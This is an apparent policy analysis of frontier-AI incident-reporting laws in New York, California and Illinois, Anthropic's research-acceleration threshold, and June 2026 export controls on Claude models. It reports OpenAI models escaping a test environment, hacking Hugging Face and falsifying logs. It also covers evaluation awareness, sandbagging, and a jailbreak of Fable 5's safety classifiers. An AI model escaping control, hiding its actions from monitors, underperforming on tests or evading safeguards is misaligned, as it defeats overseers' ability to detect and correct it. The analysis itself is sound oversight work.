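Under the original version, a developer had to report any known critical harm. It also had to report four kinds of event, but only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested; the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights; a critical failure of the controls on a model; and unauthorised use.

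The original wording covered near misses because it did not require that anyone be hurt. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that is good at designing viruses, and the police recover the copy a week later. The original would probably have required a report, because the theft shows that outsiders can get hold of a dangerous model. The amended Act requires one only if the theft leads to a death or an injury. California's legislators had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", in the words of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York adopted that limit along with the rest of California's list.

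The original Act's four kinds of event were so broad that what developers had to report depended almost entirely on the word "demonstrable". A coding agent that fixes a second bug nobody mentioned is acting other than at a user's request. An employee who borrows a colleague's password to use a model is making unauthorised use of it. The state has no use for such reports, so the requirement of demonstrable evidence of increased risk has to exclude them. But "demonstrable" could mean that some evidence exists and an expert could explain it, or that the evidence proves the risk has increased. The Act also gave no baseline for measuring the increase. A cautious developer facing a $10 million penalty might have reported far too much, while a less cautious one might have reported nothing and argued later about what the word meant. Hochul's complaint about specificity seems fair on this point.

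The amendment only partly removed the open standard. California's deception category, which New York copied, requires conduct that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the same kind of test as the original bill's, with "materially" added. The test now applies to one category instead of four, and the other three are clearer mainly because they apply only after harm has occurred.

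The Hugging Face hack happened in July 2026, before the Act's effective date, but it shows how differently the two versions work. Under the original, the behavior of OpenAI's models clearly qualified as acting in ways that no user requested, and their escape from the test environment qualified as a failure of technical controls. The state would still have had to point to demonstrable evidence of increased risk. It could have argued that the models had, without human involvement, done something that would be a crime if a person did it, which is one of the two routes to critical harm in the definition. OpenAI could have disputed this, but it would probably have had to file a report. Under the amended wording, only the deception category could apply, as in California. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine each condition of that category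 and doubt that the hack meets them all. They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. METR's later finding that the models falsified their logs removes much of that doubt, but whether the hack showed a materially higher risk is as debatable under New York's wording as under California's.

### When the 72 hours begin

The starting point of a deadline can matter as much as its length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident. In both versions of New York's law, the 72 hours can also run from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a developer to gain time by delaying its conclusion that there was an incident.

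Suppose engineers find logs that strongly suggest a reportable deception, and the company's investigation confirms it 20 days later. If "discovering" means confirming, the report to California is due on day 35. The logs already support a reasonable belief, so on the stricter reading New York's report is due on day 3. A developer that barely monitors its models still benefits, as it does in California.

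In the Hugging Face case, the original clock would have started once OpenAI had facts showing that its models had broken out unprompted and that this was evidence of a greater risk. OpenAI had the main facts by 21 July at the latest, when it announced the models' role, so a report would have been due by 24 July. The clock could have started earlier, since a failure of controls can count before the models attack anyone outside. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but the outside investigation did not cover that period, so it does not show whether those signs were enough to start the clock.

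The amended wording requires more evidence before the reporting deadline starts to run. OpenAI would have needed grounds to believe that the models had deceived it, that they had done so to get around its controls or monitoring, and that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The evidence of deception would come largely from activity logs, parts of which the models had falsified. A model that conceals its deception well can therefore delay the report.

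Arnold and Llerena think this is the wrong order, because incident reports are supposed to produce such information. They propose that developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. They care less about speed, and suggest that for many incidents like this one, the developer could send a short notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem.

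New York chose a short deadline and a narrow list of incidents. The deadline should not be a great burden, because the first report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report later. But the state would not have learned from so short a report how the models got out or whether they could get out again.

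### What the new office can change

The amended Act created an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and oversee the law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the office, which will be funded by developers' fees, as an important addition to what California has. The office may adopt regulations to implement the Act and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency.

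The office could use this power to fix much of the incident definition without a new statute. The Act does not define "materially increased" risk, so the office could specify by regulation, for example, that a model meets the test if it falsifies its logs while breaking into another company's systems. There would then be little argument that another incident like the Hugging Face hack must be reported. Such a regulation would turn part of a standard into a rule, and the office could write it after seeing a real case instead of having to anticipate one.

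If the Act counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only when it results in death or injury, the office cannot issue a regulation that counts a harmless theft as one too. But it might be able to require a separate report on thefts and escapes that hurt nobody. The Act's examples of extra requirements include information after a critical safety incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of safety frameworks. These examples suggest that legislators may have been thinking mostly of fuller reports on events already covered, though the Act expressly leaves the list open. A developer could sue, arguing that the office had restored by regulation what the legislature took out. *Loper Bright* would not decide that case, because it concerns how federal courts read federal statutes.

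In California, only the legislature can change the list. New York's arrangement is faster, but it gives companies less certainty about next year's duties and lets them lobby the office to read the terms narrowly. Arnold and Llerena favour a narrowly defined rulemaking power partly because some events will become less worth reporting once everyone understands them. New York's office can add reports more easily than it can drop them, because it cannot repeal a duty that the statute imposes.

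The office also needs people who can write good technical rules. It made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers, and the Attorney General had announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The trigger for registration is simple, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The office can charge it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

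Spangler reports that Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". She would probably need new legislation to do so. The extra requirements that the Act mentions all concern information, and a rule telling developers how to build their systems would be much easier to challenge than a reporting rule.

### Illinois and the value of agreement

Illinois became the third state with the same incident list. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the hack. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later.

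Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts with California's 15 days, but its rule for when the clock starts is stricter than New York's. New York's amended Act counts from a "determination" that an incident has occurred or from a reasonable belief, and a developer might argue that meeting either deadline is enough. That argument would move New York's deadline from day 3 to day 23 in the example of the 20-day investigation. Illinois mentions only reasonable belief, so the report is due on day 3. The developer must send it to the Attorney General as well as the state's emergency management agency, whereas New York's office only has to consider passing reports on to the Attorney General.

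Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which must describe how the developer identifies incidents. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not test it directly. Still, an auditor could discover that a company has reported no incidents because it has no working way to identify them. Unlike New York, Illinois gives its agency no general power to make rules, and only new legislation can change the state's list of incidents.

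Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus on safety frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. With one set of definitions, companies can train staff once, and states can compare reports and learn from each other's court decisions.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for the published frameworks, which developers can revise as their models change. It is less convincing for the incident list, which is itself a detailed rule. The hack came within seven months of SB 53 taking effect and appears to fall outside that list.

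Because the state laws use the same wording, they share the same gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they do not capture what happened at Hugging Face. If New York had kept its original definition, legislators could have compared the two approaches to see whether the open standard brought useful warnings or too many trivial reports. Federal law could make the gap harder to close. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to write the three state laws into federal law and then override the states. The FRONTIER Act would also displace all three, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong.

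Different state laws can reach the same companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, each law applies to any developer whose models people in that state can use, which includes practically every major developer in the world. From January 2027, a company with a reportable incident must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours, so California's longer deadline will matter little. A wider incident list in one state would likewise bring in reports from the whole industry.

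New York's office could try to create such a list by regulation. The reports would be exempt from the state's public records law, but the office may send them to other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through an existing platform for financial regulators. California and Illinois could then learn of incidents that their own laws do not require anyone to report.

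## Test results as triggers: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, and none of the three laws makes a duty depend on a test result. A test looks like the better trigger because it measures a model's ability directly, whatever its size.

AI companies have more experience with such triggers than governments do. Since 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a policy that calls for stronger safeguards at certain *capability thresholds*, levels of ability shown by tests or expert judgement. In November 2026 the company said it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators had just examined the same question, so the public account of how the company applied the threshold is unusually full.

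### What a test has to specify

A test result can work like a speed limit only if the law specifies the test, the pass mark, the tester and the date. If the law leaves any of these open, somebody has to use judgement to decide it.

Suppose a law restricts any model that can complete more than half of a fixed set of hacking tasks, and a new model has a 20 per cent chance of completing each task on any one attempt. A tester who allows one attempt per task will record a score of about 20 per cent, well below the mark. A tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will expect

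1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89,

or 89 per cent, which is far above it. Neither tester has made a mistake. *Elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, also includes giving it better tools and training it further on similar tasks. A pass mark therefore means little unless the law also specifies how hard the tester must try. The date matters because a test just before release comes too late to protect the model from theft during training, and because customers may later find better ways to use the model than the tester did.

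The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped its prespecified tests in October 2024, about a year after the policy's first version. It also dropped a sixfold safety margin between the tested model and the threshold, and a rule about spending 1 per cent of compute on elicitation. Developers instead had to make a positive case that a new Claude model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

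So Anthropic moved from something like a rule to something like a standard, for much the same reason Korobkin gives for preferring standards where the right answer keeps changing. A legislature that wrote a named test into a statute would have the same problem, and would have to pass a new statute to fix it.

### What counts as a doubling

The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 allows two ways of meeting the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The company treats acceleration as dramatic if:

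- it "observe[s] or expect[s]" its models' overall abilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models;
- automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips; and
- continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

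A doubling in the rate of progress seems measurable. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, a developer makes two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 81 / 3 = 27-fold gain, or three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and chips for experiments matter about equally. The pace of discovery then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra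 estimates that the required increase in labour is four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten as researchers use up the easier discoveries. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, though people are often poor judges of how much AI tools help them.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. It decided in the July change that AI merely offsetting a slowdown would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of AI rapidly improving itself. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the usual rate, AI would have doubled the pace without any visible acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

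### Just under two

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of the August 2026 report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face hack, also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed twofold.

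METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" is accurate, but as METR pointed out, "about two" would be more informative. A numerical threshold encourages this kind of reporting because it makes a tiny difference look like the difference between safe and unsafe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

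METR did not conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not, though they were not certain even with access to the internal data.

Anthropic's February report also drew criticism. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and for the breadth and framing of its questions. Without an outside reviewer, the public would have had only Anthropic's own reading of the survey.

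### METR's measurement

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

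The main public evidence is an index, based on one from Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. Comparing how fast that score rose in different periods gives the speed-up, but the result depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the speed-up was about 1.7 in Anthropic's earlier public documents and is about 1.9 with the company's newest internal models included. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. An outsider would therefore have had trouble detecting the acceleration.

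| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times | Zinner |
| METR's main estimate from the benchmark index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Bot Mutiny |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
| The same index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |

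The threshold speed-up of two lies inside METR's interval, and the interval is wider than it looks because the gains compound. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. A speed-up of 1.5 would then mean a 27-fold gain, a speed-up of two an 81-fold gain, and a speed-up of 2.8 a gain of about 470-fold.

If this were a legal threshold, the outcome could depend on the standard of proof. An official who needed only reasonable grounds to believe that progress had doubled could act on METR's conclusion. An official who had to show that doubling was more likely than not would struggle with a central estimate of 1.9, and one who needed clear and convincing evidence would almost certainly lose.

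The baseline is uncertain too. METR compared recent progress with a fixed period, while the policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest extended period of progress without significant AI help, so somebody has to decide when that help became significant. The policy also requires a comparison with the pace the company would expect without AI, which nobody can observe.

Somebody then has to decide how much of the extra speed AI caused. METR guessed perhaps 80 per cent but called that figure substantially uncertain. At a total speed-up of 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the baseline. The policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so 80 per cent is probably more than enough, though 1.72 would fall well short if AI had to double the pace by itself.

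Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" before publication. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since the worry behind the threshold is that AI progress may become too fast to manage. But readers still have to trust METR on the points that matter most, including why it thinks AI is responsible. A regulator could demand the unredacted evidence if a statute gave it that power. A court reviewing an order based on that evidence would then need a way to examine it in secret.

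### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic announced its conclusion in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 10 November for its initial public offering. According to Zinner, who quotes the filing, the company relied on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast it was progressing overall. Its observations of current models were not the basis for the decision.

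The public answer had changed several times in just over a week. On 2 November, the previous version of the filing warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the policy alongside METR's report and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, the company's documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company had met the threshold on expectation. Zinner points out that the last two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

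A good argument for counting expectations is that measured speed lags behind actual speed. Suppose the pace of research doubles on 1 January and stays at that level, and the developer measures progress over the previous twelve months. On 1 July, that period covers six months at each pace, so the measured speed is only 1.5 times the old one. It reaches two only the following January, so a developer that waits for the measurement will start its safeguards a year late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

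But an expectation is much harder for anyone else to check. Forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not discuss, and Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the models, the size of the expected acceleration or its timing. To enforce such a threshold, a state would have to prove what a company believed, probably from its emails and planning documents. A company that avoided making forecasts might be able to say it had no expectation. Legislators could close that gap by basing the threshold on what a reasonable developer would expect, but that would turn the test into an open standard.

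The company disclosed the determination in a registration statement, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. American securities law makes a company liable to investors if a registration statement is misleading about something important. This one covered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total. The risk of investor lawsuits may have done more than any AI law to make the determination public.

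### What happens after the threshold

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. The company plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans to test its models' behaviour and its defences against misuse more thoroughly. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand the strongest plausible attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt these on its own.

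Earlier versions of the policy constrained the company more. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied levels of ability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable and included a commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training past a certain point unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The company removed the trigger in February 2026, partly because an executive thought it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead. Under the current policy, the company still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

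The milder consequences may have made it easier to admit to crossing the threshold. A company that had to stop training at 2.0 would have a strong reason to find that it was at 1.97. Milder consequences are an advantage if the purpose is to get honest information, but they also mean that the admission does less to improve safety.

Meeting the threshold on the basis of expected models creates another gap. The policy requires a full external review when a risk report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that the company concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, then on a literal reading no current model is highly capable, and the requirement does not yet apply. The company can still commission a review voluntarily, as it did with METR, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose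 trustees have no financial stake in the company, can request one.

### When a company's threshold becomes a legal duty

A voluntary policy can gain legal force if a statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, as SB 53 does for large developers. Breaking a promise in the framework then violates the law. The legislature does not have to know which tests are best, because the developers supply them and can revise them as the technology changes.

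It is doubtful that this applies to Anthropic's research threshold. The policy states that where legal requirements exceed or differ from what it covers, the company addresses them in separate documents, and it gives SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as an example. The company's statement to investors therefore does not by itself show that any duty under California law has begun. A prosecutor would first have to establish what the company promises in its legal framework.

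Even if a framework contained the same threshold, its wording would make a violation hard to prove. Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that its conditions hold, so the trigger is the company's own determination. An Attorney General could prove in court that AI had made research two and a half times as fast without proving that the company had determined that the conditions held. A law could fix this by making the duty depend on the facts instead of the developer's opinion of them.

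The deeper weakness is that the developer writes the threshold. It can choose a high number, a vague description or a mild consequence, and change any of them later. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The July revision took effect a week before the date when METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold. The company gave a sensible reason for the revision, and the new wording did not prevent the later finding. Even so, a company that can revise its own threshold is less constrained than a driver, who cannot redefine a speed limit even for a sensible reason.

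Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Until a government sets up a body to do this, the company's chief executive and the same officer make the final decision.

### Gaming the test

Unlike a compute figure, a model's behaviour might change depending on whether anyone is looking. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An *alignment evaluation* tests how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it deceives its user when it has a reason to. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a regulator can learn little from a clean result about how the model will behave in ordinary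 use.

The 96 per cent figure does not show that the model's suspicion changed its behaviour, and it concerns conduct more than ability. For tests of ability, the corresponding worry is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model that fails to solve a hard problem may be unable or unwilling, whereas solving it demonstrates the ability, whatever the model suspected at the time. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a passed test is of danger, and a law that exempts models for failing a test relies on the weaker evidence.

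Developers can get a low score more simply by putting less effort into the test. In the hacking example, a developer that allowed one attempt per task instead of ten would score far below the threshold without falsifying anything. A developer can also set a lenient standard for passing or choose a narrow test, such as general biology questions when the danger is practical laboratory help.

Companies normally want high test scores because they help sell models. A regulator could therefore compare the results in a developer's safety filing with those in its advertising. If the developer advertises that a model solves 89 per cent of the tasks but reports 20 per cent in its filing, the regulator can ask it to explain the difference. This would not work for tests of a model's ability to build weapons, which no company advertises.

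Tests also become less informative as models improve. By August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had *saturated*, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), meaning that models had reached the top of the scale. Two models that both score 99 per cent may differ enormously on harder work, and the test cannot measure that difference. This helps explain why so much of the argument about the threshold relied on trends, staff reports and expert opinion. METR's update on public models, two weeks after its Anthropic assessment, likewise describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

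Saturation matters less if the pass mark is set at the level of ability that is actually dangerous. Even if every new model then gets full marks, the law correctly covers them all, because each is dangerous in that respect. Saturation is a problem when models can pass the test long before they become dangerous. A test of routine programming might have identified the most advanced models in 2024, but by 2026 a law that relied on it would cover many ordinary ones, as an outdated compute threshold would. To replace the test in time, an agency would need harder tests ready and the power to adopt them quickly.

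### Tests run by the government

One answer to self-serving tests is to have the government run them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in September 2025 in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

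That penalty is much heavier than any in the state laws. After one day, a developer would owe as much as SB 53's maximum for a whole violation. The bill also addresses under-prepared tests by requiring methods at least as strong as those real attackers could be expected to use to get around a model's safeguards.

But the bill makes release depend on taking part in the tests, not on passing them. As worded, it would let a developer cooperate fully, see its model do alarmingly well on every test of weapons knowledge, and release it the next day. This bright-line trigger is easy to apply because officials can readily show that a developer refused to hand over its weights. The bill leaves Congress to decide later the difficult question of how dangerous is too dangerous, with the help of a plan for permanent oversight that the department would have to submit within 360 days.

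This order makes some sense because nobody has a well-supported pass mark today, and results from many models tested in the same way would help Congress choose one. In the meantime the department would have some informal leverage, because a developer that had not supplied what officials asked for would be out of compliance and could not deploy. A department that wanted to delay a model might keep asking for more. The developer could object that the material was unnecessary, but a court would then be ruling on paperwork, even though the real disagreement was about whether the model was dangerous.

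OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published in June 2026, also provides for evaluation, but its evaluator could not block a release. A developer would have less to fear from a mistaken or overcautious evaluator, and therefore less reason to hold back during the tests. An evaluator's warning could still help victims in court, but only after the harm had occurred. If a developer released a model despite a warning that it could help people break into hospital systems, and somebody then used it that way, the developer would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

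Neither proposal sets a test result that is enough by itself for an official to stop a model. The executive order of June 2026 doesn't either, since it only asks developers to give the government early access voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed outside verifiers, which could reduce the developer's control over the tests, but someone would still have to decide what result justifies an order. An evaluator can report that a model completed 89 per cent of a set of hacking tasks when given ten attempts at each. Whether that is too many depends on how well hospitals and power companies can defend themselves, which the score does not measure.

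## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic: action without a metric

No US law sets a test score at which officials may stop a model. But in June 2026 the government used its export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to prepare classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would then set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help officials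 choose those partners.

The order disclaims any licence requirement. Its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, but a later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. An analysis in Just Security, published before the controls, argued that a mandatory scheme would need a statutory basis, and the order invoked none.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. The tests and the framework were not due until 1 August, so the government had no official threshold to apply in June.

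### From a research report to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

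Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor flaws.

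At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless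 coding requests more often. The government does not appear to have published the standard the fix had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell why it lifted the controls when it did.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June, at the government's request, it instead released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

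### The power and the finding

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately and needs no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

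The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies "essential to national security". The second, from Commerce's regulations, requires a finding of "unacceptable risk" that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

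"Unacceptable risk" is an open standard that is easy for officials to meet. They did not have to show that anyone had been harmed or that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis. But the finding concerns particular countries, and the ban covered all foreign nationals worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

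It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software as outside export controls. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak, because showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code is not an export under the regulations, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

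Rozenshtein sees a more plausible route. The regulations control information necessary to develop or use certain items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for building hacking software. But the letter restricted entire models rather than particular kinds of answer. In January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate. After *Loper Bright*, a court would probably decide for itself what "export" means, though it might still defer to officials on how serious the risk was.

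Anthropic would have had difficulty getting that question before a court. It could apply for a licence, or appeal to an under secretary at Commerce, the department that had sent the letter. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on challenging federal agencies, so a lawsuit would have had to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead.

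Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Commerce can therefore still use the same legal theory to restrict the next model, and no developer can be sure that the theory is valid.

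### What outsiders could check

Bloomberg, rather than the government, published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If that is right, the ban blocked help that people could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and repeating the examples in one report does not show how much further a determined attacker could have gone with the technique.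 But the company also states that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, found both its old and its new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The government has offered no public evidence to the contrary.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the government imposed the export controls. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Some observers concluded that the controls were a punishment.

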